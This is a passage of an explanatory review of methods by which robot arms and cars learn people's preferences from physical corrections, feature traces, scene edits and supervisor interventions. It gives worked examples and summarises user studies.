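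Replanning with the new weights also changes parts of the path that the person has not touched. Losey and colleagues recalculate the path from the original start, although planning only from the arm's current position to the goal would be quicker. They do this because the arm would never resist if the plan always began wherever the person was holding it. If the arm still pulls upwards, the person can feel that the robot hasn't yet learned the correction and keep pushing.

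### The same rule from two other starting points

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had already found this update outside robotics, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, which deals with systems such as search engines. Suppose a search engine shows the results A, B, C, D and the user clicks on B and D. The user would evidently have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although that is unlikely to be the best possible order. In coactive learning, the system makes a proposal, the user returns something a little better, and the system adds the difference in features to its weights. This update, which Shivaswamy and Joachims call the Preference Perceptron, is the all-at-once rule with α = 1.

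They also proved how well it works. Suppose each correction achieves at least a fraction κ of the improvement that was possible. Someone who wants the cup 30 centimetres lower and always gets at least a fifth of the available benefit has κ = 0.2. The average regret, meaning the reward that the system's proposals lose compared with the best ones, then satisfies

average regret after T rounds ≤ (average shortfall)/κ + 2R‖θ‖/(κ√T)

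where θ is the user's true weights, R is an upper limit on the size of the feature list, and the shortfall is the amount by which corrections fail to achieve the promised fraction. If every correction keeps the promise, the first term is zero and the second halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples. Timid corrections make the bound larger but do not change how fast it shrinks. No algorithm can improve on this rate in general, and the system doesn't need to know κ.

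The first term shows the limits of the guarantee. For example, the low-seated coffee drinker pushes every cup ten centimetres too far. Once the robot carries the cup at the right height, each further push makes the path worse, so the shortfall stays positive no matter how many rounds follow. Random mistakes are less of a problem because a second version of the theorem requires only that corrections improve the path on average. The guarantee limits how much reward the robot's proposals lose, but it does not ensure that the learned weights match the person's.

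Shivaswamy and Joachims tested how often corrections really are improvements, using recorded searches by 16 students and five people's judgements of which results were relevant. The order inferred from the clicks was better than the original for about 60 per cent of queries and worse for about 10 per cent. For most of the rest, the clicks had not changed the order.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) applied the idea to robot arms in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. Their users watched a planned movement in a simulator and either moved one point on the path or picked a better path from a ranked list. In one example, the robot planned to carry a knife close to a flower, and the user moved a single point to keep the knife further away. Users could train the robots on household and supermarket tasks with a few such corrections, made in a few minutes,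 and the robots did well on new tasks. Jain and colleagues argue that correcting a path is much easier than demonstrating a perfect movement, which requires getting every joint of the arm right at every moment. Unlike the robot of Bajcsy and colleagues, their robots improved only on the next attempt.

The rule can also be derived from maximum margin planning, which Nathan Ratliff and colleagues introduced in 2006. This method learns from complete demonstrations by looking for weights under which the demonstrated path scores higher than the alternatives by a margin. A loss function makes that margin larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. The method reduces to the all-at-once update if one drops the loss function, handles the demonstrations one at a time and treats the intended trajectory as a new demonstration. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) instead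 derives the coactive version as a gradient descent step on a simple error measure that is large when the robot's own action scores above the person's.

This agreement makes the rule easier to trust, because the rule doesn't depend on people being Boltzmann-rational and also works if their corrections are merely improvements. But all these derivations assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has. The proof for coactive learning also assumes that the corrected object is given, while a robot that is pushed has to estimate the corrected path.

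### Tests in simulation and with people

Losey and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much the simplifications hurt performance. A point-shaped robot carried a cup across a flat world, and a simulated person wanted the cup closer to the table. In a world this small, a computer can keep a full set of probabilities over θ and calculate the best action under them. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.55 for this full solution and 0.62 for the fast method. They call the difference negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot that learns nothing.

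The comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because the fuller solution considered only two values of a single weight, 0 and 1. The fuller solution also separated estimation from control, which was the first simplification, so the figures don't measure what a robot loses by never experimenting.

A further simulation compared a robot that learned a reward from corrections with one that only adopted each bent path as its new plan. The simulated person wanted the cup kept away from a laptop. After four corrections, the learning robot avoided the laptop on its own. The other robot changed a short stretch of its path at a time and needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

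Bajcsy and colleagues then ran a study with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who had never used this robot. Its seven-jointed arm carried a cup in three tasks, tilting the cup in one, holding it too high in another, and passing over a laptop in the third. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that yielded to pushes but then returned to its old path. Because the researchers couldn't directly observe what each participant wanted, they chose the goal themselves. They showed participants the robot's path and the desired one, and asked them to bring about the desired behaviour with as little pushing as possible.

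With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, their rating of how well the robot understood them rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and their rating of it as a collaborator rose from 1.8 to 4.8.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. They rated the ease of anticipating its responses at 4.7, compared with 4.9 for the robot that only yielded, a difference well within chance. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This makes sense because a small change in the weights can make a quite different path the best one, whereas a robot that always springs back is annoying but easy to understand. A second attempt at a task also helped people slightly with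 the yielding robot but not with the learning one.

The study is good evidence that learning during a task saves effort compared with not learning. It was an easy test of the inference itself, because each task had only one unknown weight and the robot already had the relevant feature. An accidental twist of the wrist therefore could not teach it anything false about a second feature. Participants also pursued a goal that the researchers had set, so the study could not show whether the robot would have discovered people's own goals.

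### Keeping track of uncertainty

A single best estimate can make the robot overconfident. Suppose a laptop stands next to a table and the owner pushes the cup away from the laptop. The new path also avoids the table, so the update lowers the weight on both. Perhaps the owner would have been happy for the cup to cross the table, but the robot cannot represent that doubt with a single estimate.

Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, deal with this by using a Kalman filter, a method that engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is θ, and the measurement is the list of features on the corrected path. The filter assumes that the person was aiming for the best path under θ and missed by a random amount. It also allows for preferences that drift a little from one correction to the next.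 The update becomes

θ_new = θ_old + K[Φ(ξ_corrected) − Φ(ξ_planned)]

which is the old rule with a matrix K, the Kalman gain, in place of the learning rate α. The filter recalculates K for each correction from three things: how uncertain the robot still is about each weight, how noisy it takes corrections to be, and how much the features of the best path would change if the weights changed.

Suppose there is a single weight, the initial uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1, preferences do not drift, and raising the weight by some amount raises the feature by the same amount. K is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for the first correction, which leaves a variance of 0.5. K is 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, for the second correction and 0.25 for the third. A feature difference of 0.6 therefore moves the weight by 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.15, whereas the fixed rule with α = 0.5 would move it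 by 0.3 every time. If the laptop is so far from the path that a small change in its weight would make no difference, K is zero for that weight, so the robot learns nothing about laptops and stays as uncertain as before.

The robot can use this uncertainty in two ways. While someone is there to correct it, it can choose a starting position from which the path passes close to whatever it is unsure about, which makes an informative correction more likely. When it works alone, it can consider weights one standard deviation above and below its estimate and plan for the worst of them. In the laptop example, this robot would stay away from the table too, but as a precaution.

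In simulations with 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position, the filter learned the weights faster than the Preference Perceptron. It learned faster still when it could choose the arrangement, especially if it started with a precise estimate of one weight and an uncertain estimate of the other. The simulated people violated the filter's assumptions by moving only the worst point on the path, and only part of the way towards where they wanted it. No real people took part, though, and a correction that is too small but in the right direction is a mild error.

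Losey and O'Malley point out that the robot can calculate, before the person makes a correction, how uncertain it will be afterwards. This lets it choose a useful starting position, but it also means that the filter's uncertainty does not depend on whether the correction fits the earlier ones. If the owner pushes the cup down and then, from a similar path, pushes it up again, the robot becomes more certain both times. The filter measures how much evidence the robot has, assuming its model of the person is right, and does not indicate when that model is wrong.

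### Learning without a list of features

Both update rules need a list of features. If the list is incomplete, the robot still attributes each push to the features on the list. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that maps the state of the robot and the objects around it to a reward between −1 and 1. The reward of a path is still the sum over its states, but nobody has to specify in advance that height or tilt matters.

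The network learns from comparisons that the robot builds from each correction. It should score the corrected stretch of path above both the stretch the robot had planned and several nearby alternatives. The robot makes these alternatives by bending the corrected stretch at random, much as the earlier method bends a path in response to a push. For each comparison, the two-option Boltzmann formula turns the two scores into a probability that the corrected stretch is better, and training adjusts the network to bring that probability close to 1.

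The robot trains three networks separately on the same data and averages their scores. Where the scores differ, it can show the person two paths and ask which is better. It retrains after each piece of feedback and uses the new reward on its next attempt, so it cannot change course in the middle of a task.

Comparing each correction with nearby alternatives gets more information from it, which makes up for the missing features. But this assumes that the correction is better than those alternatives, whereas coactive learning assumes only that it is better than the robot's plan. If someone stops pushing early because the arm is stiff, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion, as it would with the larger choice sets described earlier.

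Mehta and Losey compared the network with the feature-based update using simulated people, who gave a real robot arm one demonstration and 19 corrections. When the robot had all the relevant features, the network did about as well in two tasks and worse in the third, keeping a cup upright. When the robot had only one of the two features, the distance to the goal, the feature-based update treated every correction as evidence about that distance. The network did better at avoiding a laptop and keeping the cup upright, but the difference was not significant for staying close to the table. With no features at all, the network did better in all three tasks. The feature-based update is therefore the better choice when a designer can list everything that matters, and the network is safer for tasks that nobody foresaw.

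They also tested the network with 15 people, each of whom taught a robot arm one of three tasks using two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Its final paths were closer to the intended ones than those of two rival methods in every task, but closer than those of a third rival in only one. The third rival copied the person's movements directly, and none of the three used hand-chosen features. Because everyone gave all three kinds of feedback, the study does not show how much the corrections contributed. In a separate simulation, corrections alone led to better results than demonstrations alone or comparisons alone. Mehta and Losey attribute the advantage over demonstrations to timing, since each correction responded to what the robot had just learned, while the demonstrations all came before it had learned anything.

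Like the simpler rules, the network relies on corrections being right on average. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who cannot reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. The same person could still watch two complete movements and say which ended in the right place. They suggest that a robot might use such differences to identify which kinds of feedback from a given person are biased, but they have not built such a robot.

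## Working out which aspect a correction was about

In the worked example, one push on the arm taught the robot that its owner wanted the cup carried low, but also that tilting the cup was slightly good. Losey and colleagues call this kind of side effect unintended learning. It is hard to avoid on an arm with seven joints, because pushing one part usually moves several joints at once. A later push to undo the mistake may have side effects too.

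### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a person means to change only one feature at a time. The robot then has to work out which one.

Suppose the person wanted to change the weight of feature i and nothing else. If the robot made that change and planned again, the features of its best path would shift in some direction, which they write as J_i. An ideal correction would shift the features in exactly that direction. Real corrections only come close, so the model assumes that

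P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

where ΔΦ is the difference in features between the intended and the planned path. The formula has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational model, and the absolute value allows for people who want less of a feature as well as more. The robot picks the feature that makes the observed shift most likely.

Calculating J_i would mean replanning once for every feature, which takes too long during a push. Losey and colleagues therefore assume that changing a weight mainly affects the matching feature of the best path. With that assumption, the most likely feature is simply the one that changed most, and the robot updates only that feature's weight:

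θ_new = θ_old + α(0, …, ΔΦ_i, …, 0)

In the coffee example, the push changed closeness to the table by 0.6 and tilt by 0.2. With α = 0.5, the one-at-a-time rule gives weights of (0.3, 0), whereas the all-at-once rule gave (0.3, 0.1). The robot no longer gains anything by tilting the cup, so the owner doesn't need a second push to correct the tilt weight. It doesn't avoid tilting either, because it hasn't learned that the owner minds. The owner can still teach it about tilt later in the task, since the robot chooses a feature again at every time step.

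Comparing changes in different features only makes sense if they share a scale. If the robot measured height in metres and tilt in degrees, tilt would nearly always seem to have changed most. Losey and colleagues therefore normalise the features so that all are equally sensitive.

The one-at-a-time rule fails when the side effect is larger than the intended change. Suppose the arm is stiff, so a push brings the cup closer to the table by only 0.3 but increases its tilt by 0.4. The rule then gives weights of (0, 0.2), so the robot learns only the mistake. The all-at-once rule would give (0.15, 0.2), which at least includes some of what the owner meant. The one-at-a-time rule also doesn't correct errors in the intended feature. The low-seated drinker who pushes every cup ten centimetres too far will still teach the robot the wrong height.

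### What happened with simulated and real people

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation where a robot, modelled as a point, carried a cup past a person to a table. The person wanted the cup closer to the table (a weight of 0.5) and did not care how close it came to their body (a weight of 0). The robot started with both weights at 0. When the simulated person corrected it perfectly, the robot learned the right weights and produced the same path under both rules.

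They then simulated a person whose corrections varied at random and also tended to pull the cup towards their body. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot during 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. The all-at-once robot had learned early on that the cup's distance from the person mattered, and the person had to use later corrections to undo that. More corrections would not have averaged out the pull towards the body, but the one-at-a-time rule could reduce its effect because the pull mostly changed a feature that the person was not trying to correct.

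The study with real people gave a more mixed result. Twelve people, eleven with technical backgrounds, corrected a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. In one task, only the weight on table distance was wrong, so the robot carried the cup too high. In the other, two weights were wrong, so it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Everyone did both tasks with both rules. The researchers explained how the rules differed and said which one the robot was using, but did not tell anyone how to push.

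When two weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule produced final weights closer to the true ones than the other rule did (p < 0.0001), and the path the robot would have planned with them was better in both height and angle. When only the weight on table distance was wrong, the two rules' final weights were about equally close to the true ones overall. The one-at-a-time robot kept the cup at a better angle but learned the table distance less well (p < 0.001), even though table distance was the only thing people were trying to teach it. Perhaps some pushes changed the angle more than the height, so the rule discarded their information about height, but the study did not test this.

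In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often. It improved what the robot had learned by the end of the task, and participants rated it as better at learning what they meant (p = 0.03) and as requiring less undoing (p < 0.01). However, they did not push significantly less or for a significantly shorter time, although the rule had reduced effort in the simulation. The paths the robot followed were also about equally good overall.

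Losey and colleagues suspect that the rule helps most when there are several things to teach. That is plausible, but they tested only two tasks, with two weights to learn in each. Participants also knew how the rule worked, so some may have deliberately changed one thing at a time.

### Preparing the update rule for imperfect people

The one-at-a-time rule makes the same assumption about everyone. A later method, *StROL* (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning; Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023), instead uses a designer's prior expectations about what people want and how they are likely to err. In the paper's opening example, a person pushes too hard while teaching a robot to keep a cup away from a pitcher of water, and the robot may swing between avoiding the pitcher and approaching it without settling. Control engineers have long studied this kind of instability in machines, and StROL applies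 their methods to the robot's estimate of the weights.

Let e be the difference between the true weights and the robot's current estimate, and let s be the step that an update makes. The step brings the estimate closer to the truth if

‖s‖² − 2e · s < 0

For example, suppose there is one weight, with a true value of 1, and the robot's estimate is 0. Any step between 0 and 2 satisfies the condition. A step of 1.9 overshoots but still brings the estimate closer, while a step of 2.5 makes it worse. Mehta and colleagues use the term "basin of attraction" for the set of human actions that move the estimate closer to the truth. The larger this set is, the less precise people have to be.

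StROL enlarges it by adding the output of a neural network to the ordinary update. The designer trains the network before anyone touches the robot, using a prior over the preferences people are likely to have and a model of how they err. The training program draws true weights from the prior, simulates an imperfect person teaching them, and adjusts the network to make the left side of the condition as negative as possible over many simulated pushes. If the designer expects that people either want the cup kept away from the laptop or don't care, the robot can interpret a clumsy push as a sign of whichever preference fits it better. Mehta and colleagues limit the network's output so that it never exceeds the ordinary update.

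They tested StROL on a simulated car predicting whether the driver behind would change lanes, and on a simulated arm learning which objects to approach. When the simulated people resembled those in training, StROL did better than the all-at-once rule, the one-at-a-time rule and a method, described below, that ignores pushes it cannot explain. When people were noisier or more biased than expected, StROL kept its advantage with the arm but mostly lost it with the car. When the prior was wrong, it did about as well as the other three.

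Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. With StROL, they spent less time correcting the robot and got better behaviour than with the one-at-a-time rule or the method that ignores unexplained pushes (p < 0.05 for both measures). With the other two methods, some participants gave up after a few corrections, and others pushed for a long time with little effect. The prior included the right behaviour for two of the three tasks, but not for the third, which was to keep the cup away from every object. Mehta and colleagues report lower regret with StROL on all three tasks, although their statistical tests averaged the tasks together.

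Relying on expectations disadvantages people with unusual preferences. If the network's influence is too strong, it pulls the estimate towards the preferences the designer expected, and people cannot teach the robot anything else. If it is too weak, it makes little difference. The designer has to set the strength by hand, and Mehta and colleagues recommend a weaker influence when the prior or the model of people is unreliable.

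### Pushes about something the robot does not know

These methods all assume that the robot's list of features includes what the person cares about. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes what can happen when it doesn't. A woman pushes away a robot arm carrying a cup because the arm is too close to her body. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot learns to carry the cup closer to the table.

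Updating one feature at a time would not prevent this, because table distance may well be the known feature that changed most. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help either, because the Kalman filter described earlier assumes that some set of weights is right.

Bobu and colleagues look for a sign of the problem in how people use their effort. Someone who wants the arm lower would push it straight down. If the person pushes mostly sideways and the arm happens to drop a little, most of that effort was wasted as far as height is concerned, so the push was probably about something else. The robot therefore compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and calculates

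β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary and λ sets how costly effort is. The formula comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. If a person first decides how the features should change and then chooses a push to achieve it, wasteful pushes become exponentially less likely as β rises. β̂ is the value of β that makes the observed push most probable.

In an example with invented units, a person can push the robot down or sideways, so k = 2. The robot's only feature is height, and λ = 1.

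| Push | Squared size of the push | Squared size of the smallest push with the same effect on height | Wasted effort | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 down, 0.5 sideways | 9.25 | 9 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 down, 4 sideways | 25 | 9 | 16 | 0.06 |

Both pushes lower the arm by the same amount, so a robot using the all-at-once rule would learn the same thing from each. The confidence estimate distinguishes them. Earlier, β described how reliable a person was, but here a low value can also mean that the person pushed sensibly for a reason the robot's features leave out.

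The robot still needs a threshold for a low β̂. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct one aspect of a moving arm: its distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ for each recorded push several times with different sets of features, so the same push could be about a feature the robot had in one calculation and lacked in another. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes about features the robot lacked still noticeably changed the ones it had, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned something false from them.

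With these data, the robot can turn β̂ into a probability, p, that its features explain a push. It then scales the usual update by that probability:

θ_new = θ_old + αp[Φ(ξ_intended) − Φ(ξ_planned)]

If a push changes a feature by 0.6 and α is 0.5, the weight moves by 0.27 when p is 0.9 but only 0.03 when p is 0.1. In the full method, p also depends on how well the new weights fit the intended path, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically. The robot also estimates β̂ separately for each feature, because people often change several features by accident.

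### Testing the confidence estimate

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with another twelve people, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. A robot arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. The robot had the relevant feature in only one task of each pair. Participants did every task both with this method and with a robot that learned fully from every push.

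When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less during the task (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16), so the caution did no detectable harm. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method (p = 0.005).

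Participants did not, however, think that the cautious robot understood them or completed the tasks any better. A robot without a feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright, even if it detects that a feature is missing. In this study, the method only kept the robot from spoiling other parts of the task.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) suggest other ways to respond to low confidence. A robot working on a shared task could stop and ask what the person meant, while one that is only working nearby could ignore the push and carry on.

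They also extended the method to demonstrations. A robot does not have to interpret a demonstration in real time, so they could calculate probabilities for 19 sets of weights combined with nine values of β. Twelve people guided an arm carrying a coffee cup. When people steered around a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was low for every set of weights.

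The method failed when the starting position changed. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from people's bodies now also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Avoiding the laptop explained the path well, so nothing suggested that a feature was missing. Other people ignored the laptop and took a short path, and their demonstrations gave low confidence. When the robot combined all twelve demonstrations, protecting the laptop was still the best explanation, but the robot was less confident in it than when the laptop really was the reason.

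The method can also make the opposite mistake and have low confidence in a feature it does have. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best possible path dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, which seemed more natural. A single demonstration of this kind therefore scored as a poor attempt, and the robot identified the right feature clearly only when it had all twelve.

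Giving the robot more features would not solve the problem, because with a larger hypothesis space some reward function will fit almost any single push. The robot would then need more varied evidence to notice that something is missing. It also can't tell from a low β̂ whether it is wrong about the reward or about people. Someone who wants the cup lower but pushes at an awkward angle produces the same low β̂ as someone who is pushing the arm away from their body. Mehta and colleagues point out that when people's corrections are very noisy, a robot that ignores unexplained pushes may learn nothing.

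### Teaching the robot a missing feature

When a robot cannot explain a push, it can ask the person to teach it the missing feature instead of ignoring the push. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot does this by asking for "feature traces" when β̂ falls below a threshold. In a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot about a laptop, for example, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

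A neural network learns the feature from these traces. It takes in the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it and returns a feature value φ between 0 and 1. Since the feature should get weaker along a trace, every earlier state should score higher than every later one. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the two-option Boltzmann formula gives

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

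and training pushes this probability up for every such pair. The traces in these experiments had 39 states on average, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs. Ten of them therefore supply 7,410 comparisons. The method also trains the network to give the starting states of all traces the same value, and likewise the final states. Otherwise the feature might fall along every trace but reach quite different values at the ends.

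After learning the feature, the robot adds it to its list with a weight of zero. It then uses the push that it could not explain earlier to update that weight.

The robot could instead learn a whole reward from demonstrations with a neural network, but a demonstration has to teach it what matters and how much at once. Good demonstrations also rarely pass through bad states, such as a cup directly above a laptop, whereas a trace can start there.

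Bobu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real robot arm, using data from an expert. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third: distance from the laptop, from the table or from a person. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true rewards than those learned from demonstrations at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). With ten traces or ten demonstrations, the traces also led to better paths between 100 randomly chosen pairs of start and end points (p = 0.0001). Traces did better even though the demonstrations contained more states and the method that learned from them also had the known features.

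People new to the method could also teach features. Twelve people, all with technical backgrounds, gave ten traces for each of the three features. They moved a simulated arm with a cursor because the pandemic ruled out an in-person study. Their features were far more accurate than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and somewhat less accurate than the expert's, although the latter difference was not significant (p = 0.096). Rewards that used these features were still more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. However, an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights, so the participants did not teach the complete reward.

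The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. Someone who has just pushed a robot away has to identify the reason themselves and then think of movements that show it. This is easy when the feature is distance from a laptop but harder when it is something like comfort. Bobu and colleagues expect that people would also find it cumbersome to teach strict limits.

The same ambiguity can arise when the network learns a feature. A person who moves the robot's hand away from a laptop may also turn the hand, so the traces fit a feature about orientation as well as one about distance. Bobu and colleagues found that such accidental correlations made it surprisingly difficult to train the network on positions and orientations together, so they gave it one or the other, depending on the feature. A designer therefore still had to know roughly what kind of feature the person would teach.

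*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) applies feature traces to robots that learn before a task instead of during it. People teach each feature separately and then give demonstrations that show how to combine them.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

In a feature trace the robot still moves, so its position changes relative to everything around it. If a cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* avoids this by having the robot replay the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. The path, speed and posture stay the same, so only the objects that moved can explain the improvement. If the person slides the laptop away but leaves the cup, the cup was not the problem.

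People can also use scene edits to express preferences that no movement of the arm would show, such as wanting a cup on the table to stand further from a laptop. But scene edits give no information about how fast the robot should move or what posture it should take, because those stay fixed. The researchers therefore propose using scene edits alongside corrections of the robot.

Their method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), learns features from either kind of trace. They built two types of model for it:

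- The relational model scores each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type and attributes such as whether it is fragile, then combines the scores. Because it uses relative positions, sliding a laptop to the left has the same effect as moving the hand to the right.
- The graph models, of which there are two versions, receive the layout of the scene and have to learn for themselves which relations between objects matter.

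The researchers compared these with feature expansive reward learning on three problems. When the robot only had to avoid a laptop, all the models learned the feature from movements of the arm. Only the relational model learned it equally well from scene edits. The graph models made the area to avoid much too large, and the older method had too little information about the scene to learn the feature properly.

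In the next test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and the robot did not need to avoid the cup. When the traces moved the arm, every model learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. Traces that instead moved the laptop away supplied the missing evidence, but only the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The graph models again marked too large an area, and the older method did not connect the feature with the laptop.

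In the third problem, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The researchers moved the arm, holding an open cup, away from the laptop, then added closed-cup traces, which they labelled as showing no preference. The older method could not represent the difference between the cups, so it learned the same feature for both. FERRET's models could represent it. The graph models did best on this problem, with almost no error for the closed cup, so no single model was best on every problem.

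The researchers generated all the traces themselves instead of running a user study. They knew which object mattered and moved only that one, whereas someone tidying a crowded table might move the laptop and the cup together, making it unclear again which one the correction was about. They plan to study how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. If most people reach for the arm out of habit, a robot may have to ask them to move the objects instead.

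## What the timing and order of corrections reveal

People often have to correct a robot several times, and each correction depends on the ones before it. A robot that interprets each push separately misses this dependence and ignores the time between pushes, when the person was watching and chose not to step in.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, the owner picks the low, slow path, and the robot's belief that the owner is cautious rises from 0.5 to 0.77. Suppose a faulty button sends the same press twice. A robot that treats the two signals as independent choices applies Bayes' rule twice, and its belief rises to

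0.88² / (0.88² + 0.27²) ≈ 0.91

although it has learned nothing new. If the button sent the press ten times, the robot would put the chance that the owner is in a hurry below 1 in 100,000.

Bajcsy and colleagues' update rule has a similar problem, because it counts one long push as many observations. A smaller learning rate reduces the weight of each observation, but a slow push still counts for more than a quick one.

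### Corrections that only make sense together

Double counting makes a robot too confident. Treating corrections as independent can also lead it to the wrong conclusion. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. The owner wants the bag on the dry side and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can push only one arm at a time, so the first push distorts the bag and the second restores its shape. A robot that looks at the first push alone will conclude that the owner doesn't mind the bag being distorted.

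An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose one push moves an arm to the dry side, and each arm there is worth 1 point. A careful owner also loses 2 points while only one arm has moved. The careful owner's reward is then −1 after the first push and 2 after the second, while a careless owner's is 1 and then 2. The owner has two moves and can use each to push an arm or do nothing. The robot initially assigns probability 0.5 to each kind of owner and uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1.

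| What the robot considers | Probability if the owner is careful | Probability if the owner is careless | Belief in "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first push only | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Both pushes, as independent choices | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Both pushes, as one sequence | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the robot compares the two pushes with every other way of using two moves, and gives the state after the first push half the weight of the final state. A careless owner could easily have stopped after one push, while a careful owner had a strong reason to make the second. The two pushes together are therefore evidence that the owner is careful, even though the first seemed to suggest the opposite.

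Li and colleagues score a sequence of K corrections by what they call its accumulated evidence:

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−t) R(ξ_t; θ) − λ Σ‖a_t‖²

Here ξ_t is the path after the t-th correction, R(ξ_t; θ) is its reward under the weights θ, and a_t is the person's push. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the intermediate paths count. With δ = 0 only the last path counts, and with δ = 1 all the paths count equally. Including the intermediate paths reflects the idea that people won't let the robot crush the bag on the way to a good result, even to save a push. The second term penalizes effort.

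The probability of the observed corrections is proportional to exp(D(θ)). To calculate it exactly, the robot would have to sum exp(D(θ)) over every sequence of corrections the person could have made. Li and colleagues replace that sum with its largest term, the one for the best-scoring sequence of K corrections under θ. If someone with weights θ could have got the same result with much less pushing, the observed sequence scores far below the best one, and θ becomes less likely. This approximation loses some information. In the grocery example, it would leave the robot's belief at 0.50 because the observed sequence is the best one for both kinds of owner.

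Finding the best sequence means choosing when and how to push. The program picks random times, optimises the pushes for those times, and repeats with other times. It does this before the task starts, for a limited list of possible weights, so during the task the robot only has to score the corrections it receives.

Li and colleagues compared the sequence method with two others. One treated every correction as independent. The other compared the final path with the original one, so it could not help during the task. Nine people each corrected a pair of real robot arms in five trials, and the robots had to infer which of three reward functions the person had in mind. The sequence method was right 82 per cent of the time, the final-path method 53 per cent and the independent method 31 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The independent method sometimes favoured the right reward at first,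 then moved away from it as more corrections arrived.

In an online task, 15 people steered simulated robots with the arrow keys. With a single robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections, because people could correct nearly everything. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final-path method did much worse than the sequence method. The advantage of the sequence method therefore depends on how much the corrections constrain one another, and the researchers designed the two-robot tasks to create such constraints. They also told participants which reward to pursue and included that reward in the robot's short list of possible rewards.

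### Learning from silence

All these methods learn only when someone pushes. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) argued that a decision not to step in is feedback too. A longer account, *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), applies the idea to a small self-driving car, with a supervisor who watches and can take over. The method assumes that the supervisor leaves the car alone while its driving is good enough, even if they would have driven differently, and takes over as soon as it isn't.

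The car learns a cost for each action in each situation, and the supervisor's behaviour puts limits on that cost. The cost should stay below a threshold while the supervisor does nothing, except in the last 15 steps before a takeover (about three metres of driving), when it should be above the threshold. The car plans 15 steps ahead, so it has usually been heading for trouble for about that long by the time the supervisor reacts. During the takeover, the supervisor's action should have a lower cost than any alternative. Training reduces how far the costs break these rules. For example, if the threshold is 0, a cost of 0.4 that should have been below it adds a penalty of 0.4.

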